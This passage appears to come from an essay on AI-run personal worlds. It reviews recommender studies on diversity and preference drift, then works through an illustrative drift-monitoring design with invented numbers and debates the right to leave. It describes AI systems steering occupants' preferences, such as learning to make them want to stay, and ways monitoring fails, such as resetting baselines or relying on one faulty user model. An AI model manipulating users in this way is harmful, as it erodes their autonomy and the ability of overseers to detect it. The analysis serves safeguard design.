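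By contrast, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) found that a better recommender slightly broadened what people watched. The live experiment compared 8.5 million Netflix subscribers, some with a recommender frozen at the start and others with one that engineers kept improving for 60 days. The improvements made recommendations 5.7% less concentrated on a few titles and viewing 1.2% less concentrated. People also watched 1.2% more distinct titles on average. The gains went mostly to moderately popular titles, because the better system needed less data to work out who would like them. All the researchers worked for Netflix, and the experiment compared a good recommender with a slightly better one rather than with no recommender. The result still undermines the idea that better personalisation must narrow what people watch.

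### Whether people want the variety

In Slokom and Bellogin's *Beyond Centralization* (2026), 22 people used a film recommender for 53 days and could switch between standard recommendations and a varied mode. The varied mode mixed 60% genre-diverse films with 40% personalised ones. Participants clicked on 65.37% of the standard recommendations and 62.07% of the varied ones. The researchers conclude that variety works best as an option that users control.

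With only 1,867 recommendations, the study is too small to support much of a conclusion. If these had been split evenly between the modes, the gap of 3.3 percentage points would be only about one and a half standard errors, and the uncertainty is larger because the same 22 people clicked repeatedly. People also chose when to use each mode, and may have turned to the varied one when nothing appealed to them.

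Bianchi used a language model to simulate 300 users choosing between lists of films. The model preferred the exploratory list 72.7% of the time when the lists had five films and the users had long histories, but only 37.7% of the time with ten films and short histories. Neither kind of list predicted taste well. At most 3% of lists contained a film that the real person behind the profile later rated highly, compared with 65% to 80% for a conventional recommender.

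Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, looked for the point at which more novelty stops helping. They also found that people with short histories reached that point earlier, which would be a reason to introduce variety gradually. But they used old records of people's film and music choices, and counted a recommendation as useful if it included what the person had chosen next. Nobody in the data had seen the novel recommendations, so the study cannot show that novelty tired anyone. There is some evidence of a drawback from live use. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024), a book app that nudged readers towards unfamiliar genres widened their choices but reduced the time they spent on the app.

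### Whether varied exposure changes later interests

People often engage with the added content when their feed becomes more varied. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses as a benchmark a YouTube experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which nudging the algorithm towards news raised the share of news in the feed by 12 percentage points and in viewing by 16. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) describes a Pinterest experiment in six countries that balanced the skin tones in suggested content. Engagement with the previously under-represented content rose by 15%, with no effect on overall activity.

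People's choices from a changed selection do not show whether their interests have changed. Sun and colleagues came a little closer to testing this in a five-week trial with 120 American newsletter readers, of whom 67 clicked on anything. All three groups got news calibrated by topic, and two also got a balance of domestic and world news that matched the day's supply. In the group that got only this added change, the mismatch between that supply and what people read fell by about 93% relative to the topic-only group. In surveys, the share who thought a newsletter should offer both kinds of news held steady in the two balanced groups and fell in the other, but this is only weak evidence because just 28 people answered any survey. Past topic interests also predicted clicks more strongly in the balanced groups, which suggests that readers picked familiar subjects out of the wider selection.

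The best evidence that tastes themselves can widen comes from music. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro and Gómez, 2022), 110 people received varied electronic music every day for 12 weeks. Most had not known or liked the genre much beforehand. Participants became more open to it and lost some of their preconceptions, both favourable and unfavourable. Some of this might have happened even if the electronic music had not been varied.

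Showing people political views they disagree with could harden their own. In a 2018 experiment, the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats moved slightly to the left, though that shift could be due to chance. But in a Facebook experiment published by the economist Ro'ee Levy in 2021, people offered subscriptions to news outlets from the other side grew less hostile to the opposing party, and their political opinions did not detectably change. In the YouTube experiments by Liu and colleagues, balanced recommendations did not noticeably harden opinions either.

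It therefore seems possible, but not typical, for opposing posts to harden people's views. The effect may depend on whether people see the other side's reporting or its insults. If a rule only counts opposing posts, the recommender still selects which ones people see. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender showed partisans opposing posts because this made them click more on posts from their own side. Designers who set a minimum share of opposing views should have a person, rather than the recommender, choose the material.

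### Many paths to the same place

The system running a personal world can satisfy any of these rules with content it makes itself and still shift the occupant's preferences in one direction. In one week, for example, it might offer her a cookery class, a mountain walk, a village feud and a concert, which would count as very different on a similarity score. But she might do all of them with artificial friends, and each might leave her slightly less interested in her sister.

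A designer could compare events by their predicted effects on the user instead of their content. The re-ranking formula would then treat the walk and the concert as near-duplicates, because both pull her away from her sister. This would rely on a user model, which would be subject to the same errors that affect drift penalties.

A stronger remedy is regular contact with people and sources that the system does not control. The occupant could read a newspaper written for the general public, use a library with a fixed catalogue, receive her sister's letters unedited, and spend time with people from other worlds. The system must not select, rewrite or schedule any of this. Like her reviewers, these people and sources should be independent of the company that built her world.

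Access alone may not be enough. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, an 18-month field experiment gave people in China access to an uncensored internet. Access by itself did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive information. Temporary encouragement did, and they kept seeking it out after the encouragement stopped. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* concludes that censorship works partly by suppressing demand for what it hides. An occupant could similarly lose interest in outside news, without anybody forbidding it, because everything in her world is more entertaining. She may need someone outside to encourage her now and then.

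She would also need a lot of contact with the outside. In the exposure equation of Curmei and colleagues, a person's preferences move towards the average of what she encounters. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, everything in her world promotes a view at 1 and everything outside it sits at 0. If a seventh of her experience came from outside, she would still settle at about 0.86. But the equation gives every encounter equal weight, and a frank conversation with her sister might count for more than a pleasant evening with artificial friends. She can also learn things about her world from outside sources that she would never learn inside it.

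### Forced variety as another kind of steering

Adding variety can itself change people's preferences. Someone who makes Maria read about politics is trying to change her, or at least accepts that she may change. The music study succeeded by making people more open to a genre they had not asked for. If exposure makes people like what they encounter, giving everyone the same balanced mix would make their tastes more alike. Someone who chose a personal world set in a quiet, devout village could reasonably object if its designers kept adding nightclubs.

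Designers cannot avoid the objection by leaving variety out, because a narrow world also shapes the person living in it, but they can choose forms of variety that interfere less. A rule could keep alternatives within easy reach without requiring anyone to use them. For example, the devout villager could have a road to the city and letters from people who live there, but no nightclub next door. The designers could also let her decide before she moves in which kinds of unfamiliar experience she wants, and how much. They should not give the system extra reward for any particular change that follows.

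Whether to let her switch the variety off later is a harder question. She may be tired of it for good reasons, or the system may have made everything else less appealing. One compromise would let her reduce the variety inside her world whenever she likes, but require her to talk with someone the system does not control before changing her outside contacts. She could still choose not to read the letters, but the system could not stop them from arriving.

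## Combining the safeguards in one personal world

To protect an occupant for decades, an operator would need to run several of these safeguards together. The design below is illustrative and its numbers are invented. It follows only the occupant's preference for human over artificial company, through her first ten years.

Once a year, an outside researcher asks her to choose between imagined weeks with different mixes of real people and artificial friends. Her choices give a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning a stronger preference for human company. She scores 0.60 when she moves in. Similar people on the waiting list lose about 0.01 a year, so without the system she would probably score 0.50 after ten years. In her world the score falls by 0.04 a year, because her artificial friends are always free and never sulk.

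The test works only if she knows which of her friends are artificial. If she had forgotten, as Yampolskiy suggests occupants should, the researcher could not ask the question.

### The drift limit

The researcher compares her score with the one expected without the system:

gap = expected score − measured score

A gap above 0.05 sets off an alarm, and outsiders investigate. If the gap exceeds the limit of 0.10, the system has to stop adapting her social life to her responses. She keeps her places and friends, since removing them overnight would be cruel.

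| Year | Score in her world | Expected without the system | Gap from first record | Gap if the baseline resets each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The alarm sounds in year 2, and she passes the limit in year 4 if nobody has acted by then.

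The last column shows the main way this design can fail. Suppose the operator restarts the forecast each year from her current score. At the start of year 5 she scores 0.44, so the forecast for the end of that year is 0.43. She then scores 0.40, which is 0.03 below the forecast. The gap is this small every year, so the alarm never sounds and an induced shift of 0.30 goes undetected.

An operator could make this mistake with good intentions, since a fresh baseline seems more accurate and does not hold her to who she used to be. The company could also make it by accident when retraining its user model or moving her records to new software. If the company also re-estimated her normal rate of change from her recent scores, it would expect a fall of 0.04 a year, and the gap would shrink to zero.

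Adding up the yearly gaps would recover the full 0.30, if someone kept them and the expected rate still came from people outside. It is simpler to keep the first record permanently and calculate every forecast from it.

### False alarms and missed ones

Her answers will also vary with her mood and with whether somebody has just let her down. Assume that the error in the measured gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the system has no effect on her at all, the chance of a false alarm in any year is

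P(error > 0.05) = P(Z > 1.25) ≈ 11%

where Z is the error divided by its standard deviation. If the errors are independent from year to year, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 1 − 0.894¹⁰, or about 67%.

The same errors can hide a real shift. In year 2 the true gap is 0.06, and the alarm has only about a 60% chance of sounding. That chance rises to 84% in year 3. The alarm has about a 4% chance of staying silent through all three years, so the design will probably catch this drift, though perhaps a year late.

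Protecting more preferences makes false alarms more common. With twenty preferences and independent errors, even a harmless system would trigger at least one false alarm in about 89% of years, and reviewers would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

Raising the threshold to 0.08 would cut false alarms to about 2% a year for each preference, but the true gap would not cross it until year 3. Averaging four tests is better because it halves the error to 0.02 and cuts false alarms to 0.6% a year, or 6% over ten years, without moving the threshold. This requires the four errors to be independent, so the researcher should spread the tests over the year. Four tests in the month after a quarrel with her sister would all be wrong in the same direction. An error in the first record would affect every later comparison, so the researcher should take that test several times too.

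### When the alarm sounds

The researcher first repeats the test. Until the results are in, the system is not allowed to increase the share of her time she spends with artificial friends. This limit does her little harm if the alarm is false.

If the gap is real, investigators have to work out how much of it the system caused. The expected fall of 0.01 a year is an average for people on the waiting list. If this woman would have lost 0.03 a year without the system, the system caused only 0.02 of her fall by year 2, although the measured gap is 0.06. Her sister may know whether the woman was already withdrawing before she moved in.

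The repair depends on the cause. The designers can change the reward if it favours evenings with artificial friends, reduce the number of those evenings if exposure alone is changing her, or have the system check its guesses with her if it has misread her.

The reviewers can show her the results and have the system make human company as easy to arrange as artificial company. Ordering the system to bring her score back up would steer her again, this time in a direction the reviewers prefer, and she may have her own reasons for some of the change.

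She may not change back. If the system stopped influencing her after year 4, her score would fall by 0.01 a year like anyone else's, and the gap would stay at 0.12. The alarm would sound almost every year, so the panel needs a way to close the case. It could accept the shift, record its reasons and set the next alarm at 0.17, still measured from the first record. A later panel could then see how much its predecessors had accepted in total, which resetting the starting point would hide.

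### What each safeguard does

| Safeguard | Its task in this design | Does it use the user model? |
|---|---|---|
| List of protected preferences | Names human company as something to watch | No |
| Drift penalty | Makes the system favour plans with smaller predicted shifts | Yes |
| Drift limit | Blocks plans with a predicted gap above 0.10, and stops the adaptation if the measured gap passes it | For plans, but not for the yearly test |
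| Path-specific scoring | Gives no credit for evenings that she enjoys more because the system changed her | Yes |
| Short horizon with advance approval | Allows long projects, such as the cello, without rewarding the system for her later ratings | Yes, if the overseer relies on its forecasts |
| Her earlier records | Say which changes she would accept | Yes, to decide which plans to check |
| Friend, panel and AI reviewer | Investigate alarms, hear appeals and check single actions | The AI reviewer does |
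| Drift report | Tells her how she has changed | No |
| Outside contact | Keeps real people within reach | No |

The last column shows that one error in the user model can defeat several safeguards. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that artificial company has no effect on her taste for human company. The penalty on those evenings is then zero, and path-specific scoring has no predicted change in taste to correct for. The overseer receives a reassuring forecast, the system never checks its plan against her records, and the AI reviewer finds nothing wrong.

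The five constraints that Kanwal and Tran propose could fail together. In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs are hidden, so the system has to infer them from her behaviour, feedback and language. One bad inference could make a policy appear to satisfy several constraints at once. For example, if five checks each missed a harmful plan 20% of the time and their errors were independent, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but they could all miss it in one case in five if they relied on a single forecast that was wrong 20% of the time.

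A second user model from another developer would help, though two models can miss the same things. The yearly test gives better protection, as long as neither model helps write or score it. The friend's visits and her sister's letters are also independent of the forecasts.

The list of protected preferences may also be incomplete, so each year the researcher could test a few randomly chosen unlisted preferences and accept some extra false alarms.

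### Where the safeguards conflict

The safeguards can also conflict. If her first record asks for a quiet village with no strangers, a variety rule that sent new human visitors every month would violate that request. In this design, her record governs life inside the village, and the variety rule covers only a minimum of outside contact that she accepts before moving in.

Outside review and accurate forecasting both conflict with her privacy. *ValueSim* (2025) presents a method in which a language model writes a person's backstory from demographic details and answers about values, then uses it to predict how that person would respond. The predictions improved as the model received more information about the person. A good user model of the occupant would therefore need intimate records, and anyone checking its forecasts might need to see them too. This design gives her reviewers only her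 test scores and a summary of how she spends her time. If repeated tests confirm an alarm, one panel member may read the logs for the relevant months. Reviewers may therefore miss harm that appears in the logs but never in her scores.

The hardest conflict is between keeping a stable baseline and allowing for growth. If the researcher compared her with a fixed score of 0.60, ordinary change alone would produce a gap of 0.10 in ten years. A forecast based on the waiting list accounts for ordinary change, but it becomes less reliable as her life becomes less like the lives of people outside.

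Writing about utopia raises the same problem over much longer periods. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks how people would live if superintelligent AI went well and nobody needed their work. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes one of the book's suggestions, that people who live long enough to run out of interesting art could slightly change what they find interesting, and do so again whenever they ran out. Someone who did this would eventually exceed almost any limit on change measured from a fixed baseline, but if the baseline were reset every year, they could change beyond recognition without exceeding the limit.

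Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) complains that Bostrom concentrates too much on satisfying the values of the culture now debating AI. The writer expects that their own feelings about having a purpose would change greatly over a life of millions of years. Bostrom gave a reason for caution on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that people's goals depend on their present circumstances and that anything that takes them too far from those is also "losing ourselves".

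No choice of baseline settles this disagreement, but the design can at least separate the changes she requests from those nobody requested. If she asks to care less about company so that she can concentrate on music, the researcher records the size of the change she wants and does not count it towards the limit. If the preference is protected, she would have to make the request during a stay outside, because the system might have caused her to want the change.

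Technology could also make a yearly test too slow. Bostrom's book, as reviewed by Hammerton (2024), discusses AI-directed brain editing that could give a person new skills without study. If similar tools could edit tastes, she could exceed the limit in an afternoon, so any such edit would need approval beforehand.

### Who sets the limits

No measurement, including the researcher's gap of 0.12, can show that 0.10 was the right limit. Someone who dreads losing touch with her family might choose 0.05, and a contented recluse might choose 0.30. In this design, the occupant sets her own limits before she moves in, with advice from someone the operator does not pay. The operator has no say, because looser limits would give its system more freedom.

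She can tighten a limit at any time. To loosen one, she has to wait six months and discuss the change with her reviewer outside her world. By year 4 she may see nothing wrong with a limit of 0.20, possibly because her preferences have drifted. The delay gives her earlier judgment some extra weight without making the first limit permanent.

The philosopher Robert Nozick would probably have disliked some of these rules. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a society of many communities, each with its own way of life, in which people may join any community that will accept them and may leave. Nozick rejects compulsory information programmes and waiting periods before someone joins a new community as paternalistic.

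Nozick is more worried about communities that change after people have joined. He accepts that "If you don't like it here, don't join" is a stronger reply than "If you don't like it here, leave", because a member may have spent much of her life and made her friends there. As a remedy, he proposes that a person can require, before joining, a contract that compensates her if the community departs from an agreed structure. She can use the money to leave.

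An occupant could negotiate a similar contract. If the gap passed 0.10, the operator would have to pay into a fund outside its control that would cover her housing and living costs if she left. This would give the operator a financial reason to prevent drift, but also a reason to hide it, so someone else must run the yearly test.

### Whether she can leave

Nozick also saw that a right to leave may not protect people whose wants somebody else has designed. In his thought experiment, anyone can imagine a world into existence, and its inhabitants may leave for worlds they imagine themselves. A creator could cheat by imagining people who want nothing more than to be slaves in his world, so they would never leave even though they were free to. Nozick therefore forbids creators from knowingly describing people in a way that produces such a want, including by giving them a past that conditions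 them to have it.

His rule covers only effects that the creator knows about, since a person can't exploit an effect he is unaware of. That reasoning fails for a trained system, which can learn, without anybody at the company knowing, to make occupants want to stay. For personal worlds, the rule should also cover effects that the operator could have discovered by testing.

The operator should not choose between versions of the system by how few people leave, either. Nozick expects departures to weed out bad communities, but they can do so only if people leave the bad ones. If one world satisfies its occupants and another makes them afraid of the outside, departures could be equally rare in both. Yampolskiy also advises against evolutionary competition between personal universes, though his concern is that it could turn their superintelligent systems against each other.

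Philosophers disagree about how much a right to leave requires. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) describes a case imagined by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas. Fatima is a wife and mother in a traditional village, content with her life. Nobody would stop her from leaving, and Kukathas considers her free even if she does not know that she could leave. He does not want to impose the ideal of an examined, self-chosen life on communities that don't share it.

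Baccarini and Perhat reply with the case of Meliha, who lives in a similar village and hates it. She stays because she does not know any other life is possible. Even if she found out, she would probably die on the journey, or arrive without the skills to live decently. They conclude that real freedom to leave requires knowing about acceptable alternatives and being able to reach them and live there.

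After ten years inside, the occupant may not know how to rent a flat or whom to call. To leave, she would need money, somewhere to stay and people who still know her. In this design, she spends a few weeks outside every year, which helps her keep some of her skills and friendships. The operator pays for the first year after she leaves, whether or not she has passed a limit.

These measures would help Meliha, but they may not help someone whose sense of identity has come to depend on her world. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) distinguishes having a right to leave from being able to use it, and describes three kinds of obstacle. A community may forbid what a person wants to do, it may punish it severely, such as by banishment, or leaving may require the person to become somebody else. Fagan cites research on married Hindustani women in the Netherlands, who have the same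 legal right to divorce as other wives. For some who suffer abuse, using that right would mean losing their community and much of their identity.

The occupant could face the second and third obstacles even if nobody forbade her to leave. By year 10, most of the people she loves exist only inside her world, where she has also become the village cellist. Her artificial friends could visit her outside if the operator allowed it, which would make leaving less painful. But the visits would also let the system keep influencing her, so the friends would have to stop adapting to her responses.

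She also needs a way to leave that the system can't contest. Discussing Bostrom's idea of zones outside utopia's safety net, Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen to a climber who falls into a crevasse there and regrets coming, and suggests that people might agree on a safe word beforehand. The occupant could have a phrase that brings a human from outside within the hour. She wouldn't have to give reasons, and the system's prediction about her sincerity wouldn't matter. She would need regular reminders of the phrase. The essay also imagines someone who lives as Napoleon for a century with no memory of an earlier life, and that person could not use a safe word.

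She might want to give up her right to leave, perhaps to show her commitment to the village. This design does not let her, because the person bound by the promise could be someone the system has changed over decades. Nozick would probably allow it, since he thinks a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery.

These safeguards don't make a contented person want to leave. Yampolskiy suggests that people could give feedback from outside while watching a recording of their lives inside, and the occupant could do this during her yearly stay outside. By year 10, with a score of 0.20, she might watch a week with her artificial friends and feel only homesick. Nobody should then force her to leave, but her decision to stay would be weak evidence that the system had treated her well. She could judge better in year 2, when the alarm goes off and her score is still 0.52. The panel could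 offer her a longer stay outside then, while she still misses her sister and has friends to go back to.
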